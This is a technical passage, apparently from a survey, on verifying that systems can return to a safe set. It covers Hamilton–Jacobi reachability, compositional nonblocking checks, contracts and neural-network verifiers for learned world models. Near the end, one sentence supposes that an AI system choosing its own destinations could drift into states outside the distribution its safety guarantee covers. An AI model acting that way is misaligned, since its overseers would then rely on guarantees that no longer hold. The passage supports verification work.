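In a continuous game, both sides act at every moment, so Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses a value function instead of counting rounds. Let ℓ(s) be a function that is at most 0 if state s is in R and positive otherwise, such as the distance to the charger. V(s, τ) is the lowest value of ℓ that the recovering party can guarantee reaching within τ seconds, starting from s. The party can force a return to R within τ seconds if V(s, τ) ≤ 0.

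The value function satisfies the equation

> ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}, with H = min<sub>u</sub> max<sub>w</sub> ∇V · f(s, u, w) and V(s, 0) = ℓ(s).

Here f is the rate at which the state changes under control u and disturbance w, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes along the motion. The control is chosen to lower V and the disturbance to raise it. The 0 is there because only the closest approach counts, even if the state later drifts away.

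For the rover in the wind, ℓ = x, and moving towards the charger at speed u against a wind w gives ẋ = −u + w. While the rover cannot guarantee reaching the charger, the slope of V with respect to x is 1, so H = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and V = x − 0.5τ. A battery with b units lasts b seconds, so the rover can guarantee a return exactly when x − 0.5b ≤ 0, or b ≥ 2x. From x = 10 with b = 12, V is 4, so the worst wind leaves the rover stranded 4 units from the charger.

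The order of the minimum and the maximum determines who can react to whom. In the equation above, the disturbance can respond to the current control but cannot foresee later ones. The order makes no difference for the rover, because its speed and the wind add up. It would matter if the rover had to choose between two gates and an opponent could shut one of them. An opponent who reacts to the rover's choice can always shut the gate it chose, but if the opponent has to commit first, the rover can take the other gate.

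Numerical solvers usually compute V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension and four bytes per point, the memory for a single copy of V grows as follows:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 40 kilobytes |
| 4 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 400 million terabytes |

A grid solution is also only approximate. The computed V may be slightly too low, so some states may look recoverable when they are not. A proof therefore needs a bound on the numerical error, and the verifier should accept only states where the computed V is below zero by at least that bound.

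### Decomposition and neural solvers

Some systems split into parts that do not affect each other's motion. In 2018 Mo Chen, Sylvia Herbert and colleagues used this property to compute reachable sets for a hovering quadrotor with ten state variables. In their model, four variables describe the motion along each horizontal axis, and two describe height and vertical speed. With 100 points per dimension, three separate grids need about 200 million points, instead of the 10<sup>20</sup> that a single grid would need.

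The quadrotor has to be at the right place on all three axes at the same moment, so proving separately that it gets there on each axis at some time is not enough unless it can hold its position on one axis while it corrects the others. Checking the axes separately can also give the wrong answer when they share a resource. If returning along each horizontal axis uses 8 units of charge and the battery holds 12, each check succeeds, but the quadrotor may not have enough charge for both.

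Neural solvers avoid the grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, represents V with a neural network that takes the state and time as inputs. Training adjusts the network to reduce how much it violates the equation at randomly chosen points. Bansal and Tomlin applied it to problems with nine and ten state variables, including one in which three vehicles must avoid each other.

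A small average error during training does not prove that any particular state is recoverable. In 2023 Albert Lin and Bansal proposed a statistical correction. Adapted to recovery, it works like this:

1. Draw random states from the region that the network considers recoverable.
2. Simulate the controller derived from the network from each of them.
3. Shrink the region until it contains no sampled state from which the controller failed.

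If a region contains a fraction ε of bad states, N independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>. If 13,809 samples all succeed, one can therefore be 99.9999% confident that at most 0.1% of the region is bad.

This is much weaker than enforced recoverability, which has to hold in every reachable state. An opponent might steer the system into the 0.1% that fails. The simulations also need a disturbance. If it comes from the network's own estimate of the worst case, the result doesn't cover more harmful disturbances.

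A bound on the violation of the equation at *every* point would give a proof. If the violation is never more than ε and the network is exact at τ = 0, its error after τ seconds is at most ετ. For ε = 0.01 and 20 seconds, that is 0.2, so a verifier could accept every state where the learned V is at most −0.2. Proving such a bound requires checking a nonlinear condition over the whole state space, which again becomes difficult as the number of variables grows.

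### Games with modes

The rover's full model also switches between modes such as Out, Wait and Back. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, extend the method to such models. They distinguish controlled switches, which the controller can make at any time within a mode, from forced switches. A forced switch occurs when the state leaves the range in which the mode is valid. For the rover, turning back is a controlled switch, and becoming stranded with an empty battery is a forced one. Either kind can reset variables, as docking resets the charge to 20.

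Their *backward reach-avoid tube* contains every combination of mode and continuous state from which the controller can reach a goal within a time limit, without first entering a failure set, whatever the disturbance does. If the goal is R, a state in the tube has a time-limited form of enforced recoverability that also requires avoiding the failure set on the way back to R.

Borquez and colleagues also describe a filter, a form of runtime assurance that overrides another controller only when necessary to keep the system out of the failure set. It first checks the proposed mode switch, including any reset, and then the continuous control in the resulting mode. They prove that the filter keeps the system safe with any underlying controller. Their experiments include simulations and a real four-legged robot, which has to choose both a discrete mode of movement and continuous controls.

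### Games with infinitely many states

Adding an opponent can make a decidable problem undecidable. Recoverability of Petri nets is decidable, although deciding it takes an extremely large amount of computation. But if two players take turns choosing transitions, no algorithm can decide in general whether one of them can force the net into a given set of configurations.

In the proof, the recovering player simulates a two-counter machine. A Petri net cannot test whether a counter is 0, so the player announces that it is. The opponent may challenge the announcement by trying to remove a token from that counter. If this succeeds, the announcement was false and the recovering player loses; otherwise the recovering player wins. The player therefore has to simulate the machine correctly, and can force the simulation to halt if and only if the machine halts.

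For such games, a verifier can look for a certificate instead. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) uses a ranking function f, as in the previous section. Outside the target, at least one of the recovering party's moves and all of the opponent's moves must lower f by at least 1. f does not have to give the exact number of steps, as the rounds of an attractor computation do, so a simple formula is more likely to work. For the rover in the wind, f = 2x works if the battery is large enough, because driving home for one second lowers x by at least 0.5 and so lowers f by at least 1.

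Some games have a winning strategy but no such certificate. Suppose an opponent first places the rover any whole number n of steps from the charger, and the rover then moves one step closer on each turn. The rover always reaches the charger, but the value of f before the opponent's move would have to be greater than every whole number n, so it can't be finite.

The paper proves that a certificate always exists for a winnable game if the opponent has only finitely many choices at each step. Under a fixed winning strategy, the possible runs form a tree with finitely many branches at each point, and every run ends. By Kőnig's lemma, the tree is finite, so the length of the longest remaining run can serve as f. But the tool searches for polynomials, and this function may not be one.

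Repeated recovery needs a slightly different certificate. *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics via a Least-to-Greatest Transformation Based on Game Semantics* (2026) uses parity progress measures, which also work on infinite graphs. For a Büchi game, the measure can be a whole number that falls with every step outside R and may rise to any value when the system leaves R. Since the measure cannot fall forever, every infinite run must keep returning to R. If a rover on a grid heads home after each trip, the measure can be the number of steps left until the rover docks, which rises again whenever the rover sets out.

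## Checking recoverability module by module

Two careful rovers share a charger that serves one rover at a time and takes 5 seconds to fill a battery. A rover waiting for the charger uses 1 unit of charge per second, while a rover that has finished charging parks nearby and uses none. Suppose both rovers are at x = 10 with b = 10. Either one could get back and recharge if it were alone. If both return, they arrive after 10 seconds with empty batteries, and one is stranded while the other charges.

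If R means that both rovers are parked, this joint state is a trap. The rovers can reach it by leaving at the same time with full batteries and driving outwards for 10 seconds. Each rover satisfies AG EF R when it has the charger to itself, but the pair does not.

Conversely, processes that get trapped when they run alone may be free of traps when they run together, as Ware and Malik (2011) note in *A State-Based Characterisation of the Conflict Preorder*. For example, the free rover is recoverable if another module always orders it home in time.

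A verifier could find the trap by checking the two rovers as one model, but joint models grow exponentially with the number of modules. Separate checks are enough for a formula that makes claims only about all paths. If it holds in every module, it also holds in the composed system, as Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian (2013) point out in *Partial Unfolding for Compositional Nonblocking Verification of Extended Finite-State Machines*. Connecting modules restricts what each can do, because an action that two modules share happens only when both allow it. This can't send a rover into the crater, but it can leave it with no path home.

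### A contract for the charger

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each module has a contract, which states what the module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Each rover could have this contract:

- **Assumption:** the charger becomes free for the rover within 5 seconds of its arrival.
- **Guarantee:** the rover occupies the charger for at most 5 seconds at a time, and lets a waiting rover go next.

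Under this assumption, a rover is safe if it keeps b ≥ x + 5 until it arrives. The verifier checks each rover against its own contract, then checks that one rover's guarantee implies the other's assumption. It never has to examine the two rovers' four variables together.

Under the contract, a rover on a straight trip out must turn round at distance 7.5 instead of 10. The contract also forbids some states from which both rovers could recover. If both are at x = 10, one with 10 units and the other with 15, the first can charge while the second waits. A joint check would accept this state, but the contract forbids it because the first rover has less than the required x + 5 units.

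### Circular assumptions

Each rover relies on the other to leave the charger in time. Such circular reasoning is sound under three conditions:

1. Both guarantees hold at the start.
2. Each rover keeps its guarantee at the next step if the other has kept its own so far.
3. Any violation of a guarantee happens at a definite moment, as with all safety properties.

If either rover ever violated its guarantee, there would be a first moment when this happened. Both rovers would have kept their guarantees until then, so by the second condition they would also keep them at that moment, which is a contradiction.

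This argument doesn't work for proving that a path exists. Suppose each rover is shut in a garage, and the switch for its door is outside, where only the other rover could reach it. Rover 1 can get out if rover 2 can, and rover 2 can get out if rover 1 can. Both statements are true, but both rovers are trapped. There is no first violation, because the lack of a way out is not a wrong step at any particular moment.

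To repair the argument, the verifier must put the rovers' ways back in order. Rover 1's way back may depend on rover 2's only if rover 2's is shorter by some measure, such as a ranking function, so that the chain of dependence ends with a rover that can return without help. Even then, two ways back may be incompatible. In the opening example, each rover has a path home, but both paths require the charger at the same time.

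An engineer can avoid both problems by replacing "a way back exists" with a deadline. With the charger contract, for example, each rover can guarantee that it will be parked within 17.5 seconds of a recall: at most 7.5 for the drive, 5 for the wait and 5 for charging. A rover that breaks this guarantee does so at a definite moment, so circular reasoning is sound. The verifier must also check that time can always pass, because a model in which time cannot advance never misses a deadline.

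### Nonblocking verification

Engineers who design controllers for factories and vehicles have long checked a form of recoverability called nonblocking. In supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, modules are finite automata whose transitions are labeled with events, such as "dock". A supervisor watches the events and disables some of them. Some states are *marked*, usually to show that a task is complete. An automaton is nonblocking if it can reach a marked state from every reachable state.

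In *A survey on compositional algorithms for verification and synthesis in supervisory control*, Malik, Mohajerani and Fabian (2023) write this property as AG EF marked, which is branching recoverability with the marked states as R. They explain that it suits supervisors because a supervisor is a safety device, which must keep the system able to finish but doesn't have to make it finish.

Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, uses a slightly different definition, in which every sequence of events must be extendable to one that ends in a marked state. The two definitions agree for deterministic automata. But in a nondeterministic automaton, the same events may lead to two states, only one of which can reach a marked state. Such an automaton can count as nonblocking under Masopust's definition even though it can get trapped, so recoverability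 needs the definition based on states.

When automata run together, a shared event can occur only if every automaton that uses it allows it in its current state. Events that aren't shared occur independently. A joint state is marked if every automaton is in a marked state. If the automata share no events, the whole system is nonblocking whenever every automaton is nonblocking.

### Conflict equivalence

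When modules do share events, a verifier can simplify a module only if the change neither creates nor hides a trap in the whole system. Two automata G and H are *conflict equivalent* if, for every automaton T, G combined with T is nonblocking exactly when H combined with T is. T stands for the rest of the system, and the definition covers every T, so a verifier can replace G with a smaller H without examining the rest.

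The *conflict preorder* is the one-sided version of conflict equivalence. A is less conflicting than B if, for every automaton T, A combined with T is nonblocking whenever B combined with T is. Replacing module B with module A in a nonblocking system therefore keeps the system nonblocking. Testing this relation takes a lot of computation. For two automata with ten states each, the time bound for Ware and Malik's algorithm includes a factor of 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion.

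Tools therefore rely on cheaper rules that simplify small parts of an automaton. One of them, the Active Events Rule, merges two states if the same events lead to both from the same places and the same events can come next. Suppose a returning rover has either a working east plug or a working west plug:

| | After "return", the rover is in | Next event | After that, it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | E | request | dock east |
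| | W | request | dock west |
| After merging | EW | request | dock east or dock west, depending on the state it enters |

In both versions, the rest of the system must accept "request" and then make both docks available, because the rover may need either one. The merge only delays the choice by one step, so it cannot change whether the system blocks. Bisimulation would keep E and W separate, because they lead to states with different possible events.

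Without the condition on the next events, a merge could hide a trap. If E needed "request" and W needed "radio", the rest of the system would have to be ready for both before the merge, but for only one of them afterward.

### The compositional algorithm

In *Modular Nonblocking Verification Using Conflict Equivalence*, Flordal and Malik combine such rules into an algorithm that avoids building the full joint model:

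1. Simplify each automaton separately.
2. Choose a few automata and combine them.
3. Find the events that no other automaton uses, and replace them with a silent event.
4. Simplify the result, using the new silent steps.
5. Repeat from step 2 until one automaton remains, and check whether it is nonblocking.

The choice in step 2 affects only the algorithm's speed. One heuristic takes the automaton with the fewest transitions and pairs it with whichever other automaton leaves the highest proportion of events to hide. If an intermediate automaton has no marked states, the algorithm can stop at once, because the whole system must be blocking.

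A version of the shared charger without batteries or clocks shows how the algorithm works. Each rover goes out, docks, charges and parks. Combining rover 1 with the charger gives five states. No other module uses rover 1's events, so the program hides them. In three of the states, the charger is free or can become free through silent steps. In the other two, rover 2 is charging. The program merges each group into one state, leaving a charger that is either "free" or "busy with rover 2". Combining this charger with rover 2 gives three states, all of which can reach R.

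The same procedure works for 100 rovers. Their joint model has about 6.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> states, but if the program adds one rover at a time, no intermediate automaton has more than 201 states.

### Industrial models

Flordal and Malik tested the algorithm on a desktop computer with 512 MB of memory. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Automata | Joint states | Largest intermediate automaton | Time | Nonblocking? |
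|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided vehicles in a factory | 16 | 2.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 413 states | 0.5 s | Yes |
| BMW central locking | 65 | 4.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1,897 states | 5.0 s | Yes |
| BMW central locking, variant | 64 | 6.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 11 states | 0.13 s | No |
| Production cell for mounting frames | 67 | 3.0 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 810 states | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Automated manufacturing system | 117 | 1.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1,050 states | 6.2 s | Yes |
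| Toy railway | 84 | 13,680 | 1,800 states | 12 s | No |
| Transfer line with 512 cells | 2,560 | 5.8 × 10<sup>924</sup> | 24 states | 3.3 min | Yes |

The number of joint states is a poor guide to difficulty. The toy railway has by far the fewest but took longer than any other industrial model in the table. The transfer line repeats one simple pattern, so its intermediate automata stay tiny even though the algorithm does not exploit this symmetry.

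Mohajerani and colleagues compared the compositional method with decision diagrams on a chain of processes that filters out prime numbers. With four filters, the compositional method checked 1.18 × 10<sup>20</sup> states in about 3 seconds, and its largest intermediate automaton had 123 states. It also succeeded with five and six filters, where the decision diagrams in the same tool failed. With six filters, however, translating the program's variables into automata took much longer than the check.

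Some other properties can be translated into nonblocking checks. Mohajerani and Lafortune (2019) translated a secrecy property this way in *Transforming Opacity Verification to Nonblocking Verification in Modular Systems* and verified a system of 4,000 automata in under a minute on a laptop.

If a system is blocking, similar methods can compute a supervisor that keeps it out of traps. *A Framework for Compositional Synthesis of Modular Nonblocking Supervisors* (Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian) reports doing this in under 30 seconds for systems with more than 10<sup>14</sup> reachable states.

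Checking module by module does not improve the worst case, since checking AG EF R for interacting components is PSPACE-complete. If no simplification works, the last automaton is as large as the full joint model. Malik and colleagues calculate that n modules require at most 2n − 1 rounds of hiding and simplifying and n − 1 combinations. If each round takes no longer than a direct check of the joint model, the method is slower by at most a factor proportional to n. That slowdown is small compared with the time saved when simplification makes the model exponentially smaller.

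### Timed modules

The automata version of the charger leaves out batteries, so it does not include the trap in which one rover runs out of charge while waiting. Modeling this trap requires measuring time.

In *Compositional Abstraction for Timed Systems with Broadcast Synchronization*, Chen, Zhang and Vaandrager (2025) simplify modules of timed automata for the model checker UPPAAL. They replace a module with a simpler one that can match each of its visible steps, including delays of the same length, and that always agrees with it on shared variables. The simpler module may skip internal steps. They prove that this relation still holds when both versions are combined with the same other modules. So any safety property that holds with the simpler module also holds for the original system, as long as the property does not mention the replaced module's internal details.

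They tested the method on two systems, with a time limit of one hour:

| System | Size | Whole model | With simplified modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer and consumers | 14 consumers | 1,656 s | 0.005 s |
| | 15 consumers | No result | 0.005 s |
| Clock synchronisation in a sensor network | 3 nodes | 0.07 s | 0.3 s |
| | 5 nodes | 186 s | 2.2 s |
| | 7 nodes | No result | 7.6 s |

In the first system, a single automaton with five locations and one clock replaces the coordinator and any number of consumers, so one check covers systems of every size. In the second, the verifier keeps two nodes in full and simplifies the rest, then repeats the check for every pair of nodes. Chen and colleagues built the simplified modules by hand, and the times do not include that work.

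The method does not prove AG EF R, because a path back to R through the simpler module may not exist in the real system. But it can prove the guarantees in a contract, such as "no rover waits more than 5 seconds for the charger". Such deadlines, together with a recovery policy, are enough to establish recoverability.

### Continuous modules

For continuous systems, a verifier can similarly compute reachable sets one module at a time, treating the influence of the other modules as a disturbance within the bounds that their contracts guarantee. For the rover, the only disturbance is a waiting time w at the charger, which is between 0 and 5. The rover starts charging with b − x − w units left, which is at least 0 if b ≥ x + 5. Ten rovers then require ten calculations with two variables each, instead of one with 20.

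The result is usually conservative, because the disturbance may include combinations that never occur in the real system. But if each module has a policy that works for every disturbance its contract allows, and the guarantees justify the assumptions, all the modules can recover together.

Continuous modules often influence each other constantly. Suppose two battery packs sit side by side and warm each other, and R means that both are at most 25 degrees warmer than their surroundings. Each pack's contract is that if the other pack stays at most E degrees above the surroundings, then within an hour this pack falls to at most 10 + 0.5E degrees above them and stays there.

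If both packs start at most 100 degrees above their surroundings and never exceed that limit, applying the contracts repeatedly lowers the bound to 60, 40, 30 and then 25 degrees. Both packs are therefore in R within four hours. The reasoning is sound because each round uses only bounds already established in the previous round.

This works because each pack passes on only half of its excess heat. More generally, with factors g₁ and g₂ for the two packs, the bounds settle at finite values if g₁g₂ < 1. Control engineers call this a small-gain condition. If both factors were 1.1, the first round would give a bound of 120 degrees, worse than the starting bound of 100. The packs might still cool down, but we could not prove it from the contracts.

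### What a module has to export

To take part in such a proof, a module of a world model has to come with more than a description of its own behaviour. The verifier needs:

- the events and variables that the module shares with others;
- the states in which the module counts as recovered, and whether it can stay there until the others have recovered too;
- the help it needs from other modules, with numerical limits such as the longest wait;
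- the guarantees it gives them, with similar limits;
- the events that would let it finish, for each state it may be in.

A list of a module's possible event sequences is not enough to tell whether it can get stuck when combined with another module. A rover with only one working plug, either east or west, can produce the same sequences as a rover with both plugs working. At a station with only an east dock, the first rover is stranded if its working plug is the west one, but the second is never stranded. Ware and Malik give a similar example in which two automata have the same completed sequences, but only one of the automata blocks when combined with a certain partner.

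Designers can also choose interfaces that make the proof easier. In *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control Using the Conflict Preorder*, Malik and Leduc connect subsystems through interfaces and give each subsystem conditions that a verifier can check locally. If every subsystem meets its conditions, the whole system is nonblocking. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) gives structural conditions under which the controlled system, combined with any one of its requirements, is already nonblocking. One condition is that the components of the controlled system share no events.

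### Couplings that defeat the method

Contracts for a shared resource become more restrictive as more users share it. With n rovers, the last one in the queue might wait 5(n − 1) seconds, so each rover needs b ≥ x + 5(n − 1). For five rovers this is x + 20, which is more than a full battery anywhere away from the charger, so no rover is allowed to leave.

A timetable would let all five rovers use their full range. If they leave 5 seconds apart and each drives 10 units out and back, they return 5 seconds apart, and the charger is free when each one arrives. But someone has to design the timetable for the whole fleet and write each rover's time slot into its contract.

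A global budget causes a different problem, because the separate module checks may all rely on the same reserve, as with the quadrotor's two horizontal axes, which share a battery. Suppose the charger can supply only 30 units before the next morning, and each of two rovers may need 20. An engineer can reserve 15 units for each, so the rovers can be checked separately again. But this rules out the case where one rover needs 20 and the other 10, which the charger could supply.

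A common cause can violate several assumptions at once. A dust storm might slow both rovers and disable the charger, but each contract assumes that everything outside its module works normally. The proofs then don't cover what happens next. Common causes also affect risk estimates. If two ways back each fail with probability 1%, the probability that both fail is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but 1% if the same storm causes both.

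The modeller can add the storm as a separate module that sends an event to all the others. But the algorithm can hide an event only after it has combined all the modules that use it, so the storm event stays visible until the end, as does the tick of a common clock. Masopust proves that checking deterministic modules is NP-complete even if they share only one event.

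## Checking recoverability in learned world models

An engineer can write a contract for a charger because its behaviour is simple and well understood. Nobody has equations for a busy street or a kitchen, so developers train neural networks to predict what will happen there. A verifier that checks recoverability in such a network has to analyse a far larger model than the rover's. It must also allow for prediction errors, because the network may predict a way back that doesn't exist in reality.

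### The size of current models

DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., *Nature*, 2025) learns tasks such as Minecraft by practising inside a world model that it also trains. The version with 200 million parameters compresses each 64 × 64 colour image, which contains 12,288 numbers, into a latent state, an internal summary whose entries have no assigned physical meaning. The part that carries memory between steps has 8,192 entries. A Minecraft episode can last 36,000 steps, but during training the world model simulates only 15 steps at a time.

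Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a world from a text description and lets a user move through it. It produces 24 frames per second, each with about 2.8 million numbers. The world stays consistent for a few minutes, and three minutes contain 4,320 frames.

A grid with 100 points per dimension, like those in Hamilton–Jacobi solvers, would need 10<sup>16,384</sup> points to cover DreamerV3's memory. Even defining R is difficult. For the rover, "at the charger" means x = 0. With a latent state, an engineer would need another network to recognise which states are at the charger, and that network's mistakes would become mistakes in the specification.

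### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The following network has two ReLU neurons and limits a speed command z, which lies between −10 and 10:

> y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 5)

The output is 0 if z is negative, z if it is between 0 and 5, and 5 if it is larger. A verifier can prove that y never exceeds 5 in three stages:

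1. **Intervals.** ReLU(z) is at most 10 and ReLU(z − 5) is at least 0, so y is at most 10. This bound is too loose because it treats the two neurons as independent.
2. **Linear bounds.** Over the whole range, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 10)/2 and ReLU(z − 5) is at least (z − 5)/2. Subtracting one from the other cancels z and leaves y ≤ 7.5.
3. **Branching.** The verifier splits the range at z = 5. Above 5, both neurons pass their inputs through, so y = z − (z − 5) = 5. Below 5, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 5. Both parts satisfy the claim.

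Linear bound propagation carries out the second stage for every layer of a large network, and graphics processors can do this quickly. The lower bound on a neuron may have any slope between 0 and 1, so a tool can adjust the slopes to tighten the final result. Branch and bound then splits only the cases whose bounds are still too loose. If n neurons may be either on or off, it may need up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases.

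### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a linear condition is NP-complete. The list of neurons that are on is a short proof of a violation, because the network is linear once that list is fixed, and a linear program can then find an input that violates the condition.

The problem is hard because a verifier for ReLU networks could solve 3-SAT. If a formula contains the clause "p or not q or r", a neuron can compute ReLU(q − p − r), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false, when all inputs are 0 or 1. For an input p between 0 and 1, p − ReLU(2p − 1) is 0 only if p is exactly 0 or 1. A network can add up these terms for all clauses and variables. Some input then gives a total of 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, so checking whether such an input exists solves the 3-SAT problem.

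*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set based on the same idea. It encodes 100 random formulas whose answers the organisers know in advance, so it is useful for finding bugs in verifiers.

Bounded recoverability is even harder to check unless an engineer supplies a recovery policy. With that policy, the verifier only has to bound what one combined network can do.

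### What verifiers solved in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for violations and propagates bounds but never branches, decided 1,551.

Some of the networks were large, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, comparable in size to DreamerV3. But the properties concerned small changes to particular photographs, sometimes to a single pixel, whereas recoverability concerns every state the system can reach. One test set consisted of vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism common in current AI models. Its designers limited them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are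 hard to verify.

Even questions about single images can take a long time to answer. The verifier α,β-CROWN failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 such questions within 1,000 seconds each, although the six image classifiers it checked had been trained to be easy to verify.

Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce a proof when they report that no violation exists. Guaranteed-safe AI would need such proofs, because others must be able to audit its certificates. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so a "verified" result without a proof is not always reliable.

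### Applying a network again and again

To check a way back, a verifier has to apply the controller or world model at every step, starting each time from the enclosure that the last step produced. If each step overestimates the enclosure's width by 2%, the enclosure is about 1.5 times too wide after 20 steps, 111 times after 238 and 20,000 times after 500. Converging dynamics or splitting the initial set can limit this growth, as with other flowpipes.

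The ARCH competition also has a category for systems with neural-network controllers. The networks in this category have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Ordinary differential equations describe everything outside the controller. The verification tool CORA decided 21 of 23 instances, and CROWN-Reach decided 21 of 22.

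Those totals conceal some difficult cases:

- **Quadrotor.** It has 12 state variables, and its controller acts 50 times. CORA proved in 33 seconds that it reaches the right height and stays there. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the initial set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to a hundredth of its width in six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of its volume.
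- **Cart balancing a pole.** The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. CORA solved it for an initial set 40% as wide in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume.
- **Spacecraft docking.** No tool solved the full problem, although it has only four state variables. In CORA's analysis the enclosure exploded, while the simulated runs appeared stable.

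Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Developers could train recovery policies the same way, since verifiability matters more for a backup controller than speed or efficiency.

### Closed loops through a learned camera

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies a car that uses a camera to brake for a stationary obstacle. A world model with about 29,000 parameters replaces the camera. It generates a 32 × 32 colour image from the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. A second network uses the image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and a third sets the braking level 20 times per second.

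Each physical condition has a fixed range, so the verifier can cover every image the model could generate. The conditions may change independently at every step, so the proof also covers weather that a real car would not encounter.

The task is to stop before the obstacle from any distance up to 60 metres and any speed up to 30 metres per second. Akinwande and colleagues divide these starting states into 10,000 cells and follow each for 238 steps. They first look for crashes by simulation. If they find none, they compute forward bounds and split the cells that remain undecided. They also compute backwards from the crash states and try to show that the forward set never meets the backward set.

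In 550 GPU-hours, the team proved that the car always stops from 4,677 cells and found crashes from 3,498. Nearly all the remaining cells had yet to be analyzed, and the team estimates that the whole problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. For an older greyscale image generator, the same procedure settled all 10,000 cells in 1,043 GPU-hours. Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak had left 38% of that problem undecided in 2025.

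If R means "stopped before the obstacle", braking is a recovery policy, and the verified cells under-approximate the recovery region. A crash shows only that this controller fails, but the equations of motion show that most of the crashes are unavoidable. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. It cannot stop in time from about 32% of the starting range. In the greyscale version, these states account for roughly nine tenths of the cells with crashes.

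More accurate networks can be harder to verify. Within about 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a simple network for estimating distance, but only 10 with a larger network that uses attention. The larger network's average error was 0.17 metres, less than half the simple network's.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves out lighting and weather, so its model draws one 96 × 96 image for each state. This makes the bounds much tighter but ignores variation between images of the same state. The algorithm splits an undecided cell along the variable that most changes the controller's actions, because most of the looseness in the bounds comes from the images. For a cart balancing a pole, this reduced the undecided share of the initial set from 21.9% to 8.2% in 800 seconds. The proof covers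 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds of motion.

In their comparison of verifiers, the more precise methods took much longer. For the cart, simple intervals took 0.07 seconds per cell but were 53 times looser than linear bounds, which took 0.8 seconds. The two most precise methods took 53 and 894 seconds and tightened the result by only about another quarter.

The table sets these systems beside the larger models. The numbers of parameters refer to the world model alone.

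| System | World-model parameters | State variables | Numbers per image | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | 200 million | more than 8,192 | 12,288 | up to 36,000 |
| Genie 3 | unpublished | unpublished | 2.8 million | 4,320 in three minutes |
| Braking car (Akinwande and colleagues) | 29,000 | 2 | 3,072 | 238 |
| Cart with pole (Geng and colleagues) | about 31,000 | 4 | 9,216 | 20 |
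| Quadrotor (Sasaki and colleagues) | none | 12 | none | 50 |

The gap is wider than the table shows, because the verified systems learn only a model of what the camera sees and use known equations for how the car and the cart move, whereas DreamerV3 and Genie 3 learn the dynamics too. The closest case in the neural-network competition is a small six-input model trained to imitate a quadrotor moving in a plane, for which tools check a Lyapunov function.

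The number of state variables is the main obstacle. Dividing each of four variables into 100 parts would produce 100 million cells. If each cell took as much GPU time as the average cell in the greyscale braking problem, checking them all would take about 10 million GPU-hours.

### What sampling can guarantee

Sampling avoids this growth because it only has to run the model, however large the network is. Conformal prediction turns the samples into a guarantee. For example, an engineer could measure how much charge a rover really needs to get home:

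1. Choose 999 trips at random, and record how much more charge each one used than the model predicted.
2. Sort the results and take the 990th smallest, q.
3. Add q to the model's prediction for the next trip.

If the next trip comes from the same distribution as the others, this allowance is enough with probability at least 99%, because the new trip is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV includes a conformal method that scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

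The guarantee is an average over trips and does not bound the risk from any particular state. If 1% of trips go through dunes and the rover gets stuck on all of those trips, the 99% guarantee may still be correct. But an AI system that chooses its own destinations might start visiting the dunes every day, and its trips would then no longer come from the distribution the guarantee covers.

Engineers also have to choose what counts as one sample. If each of 238 steps has a 1% chance of failing, adding up the risks gives a useless bound above 100%. Treating the whole trip as one sample avoids this sum.

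A targeted search is better than random sampling at finding failures, but it can still miss them. The neural-network competition includes a test set with deliberately hidden violations that are hard to find with standard search methods. Branching recoverability fails if even one trap is reachable, so a search that finds no traps does not prove recoverability.

### Charging model error against the recovery region

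Suppose a learned model predicts that the rover drives at speed 1, but its real speed may differ by up to 10%. A rover at x = 9 with b = 9.5 gets home in the model but not at a real speed of 0.9. As on the rough ground in an earlier section, the verifier should certify a state only if b ≥ x/0.9.

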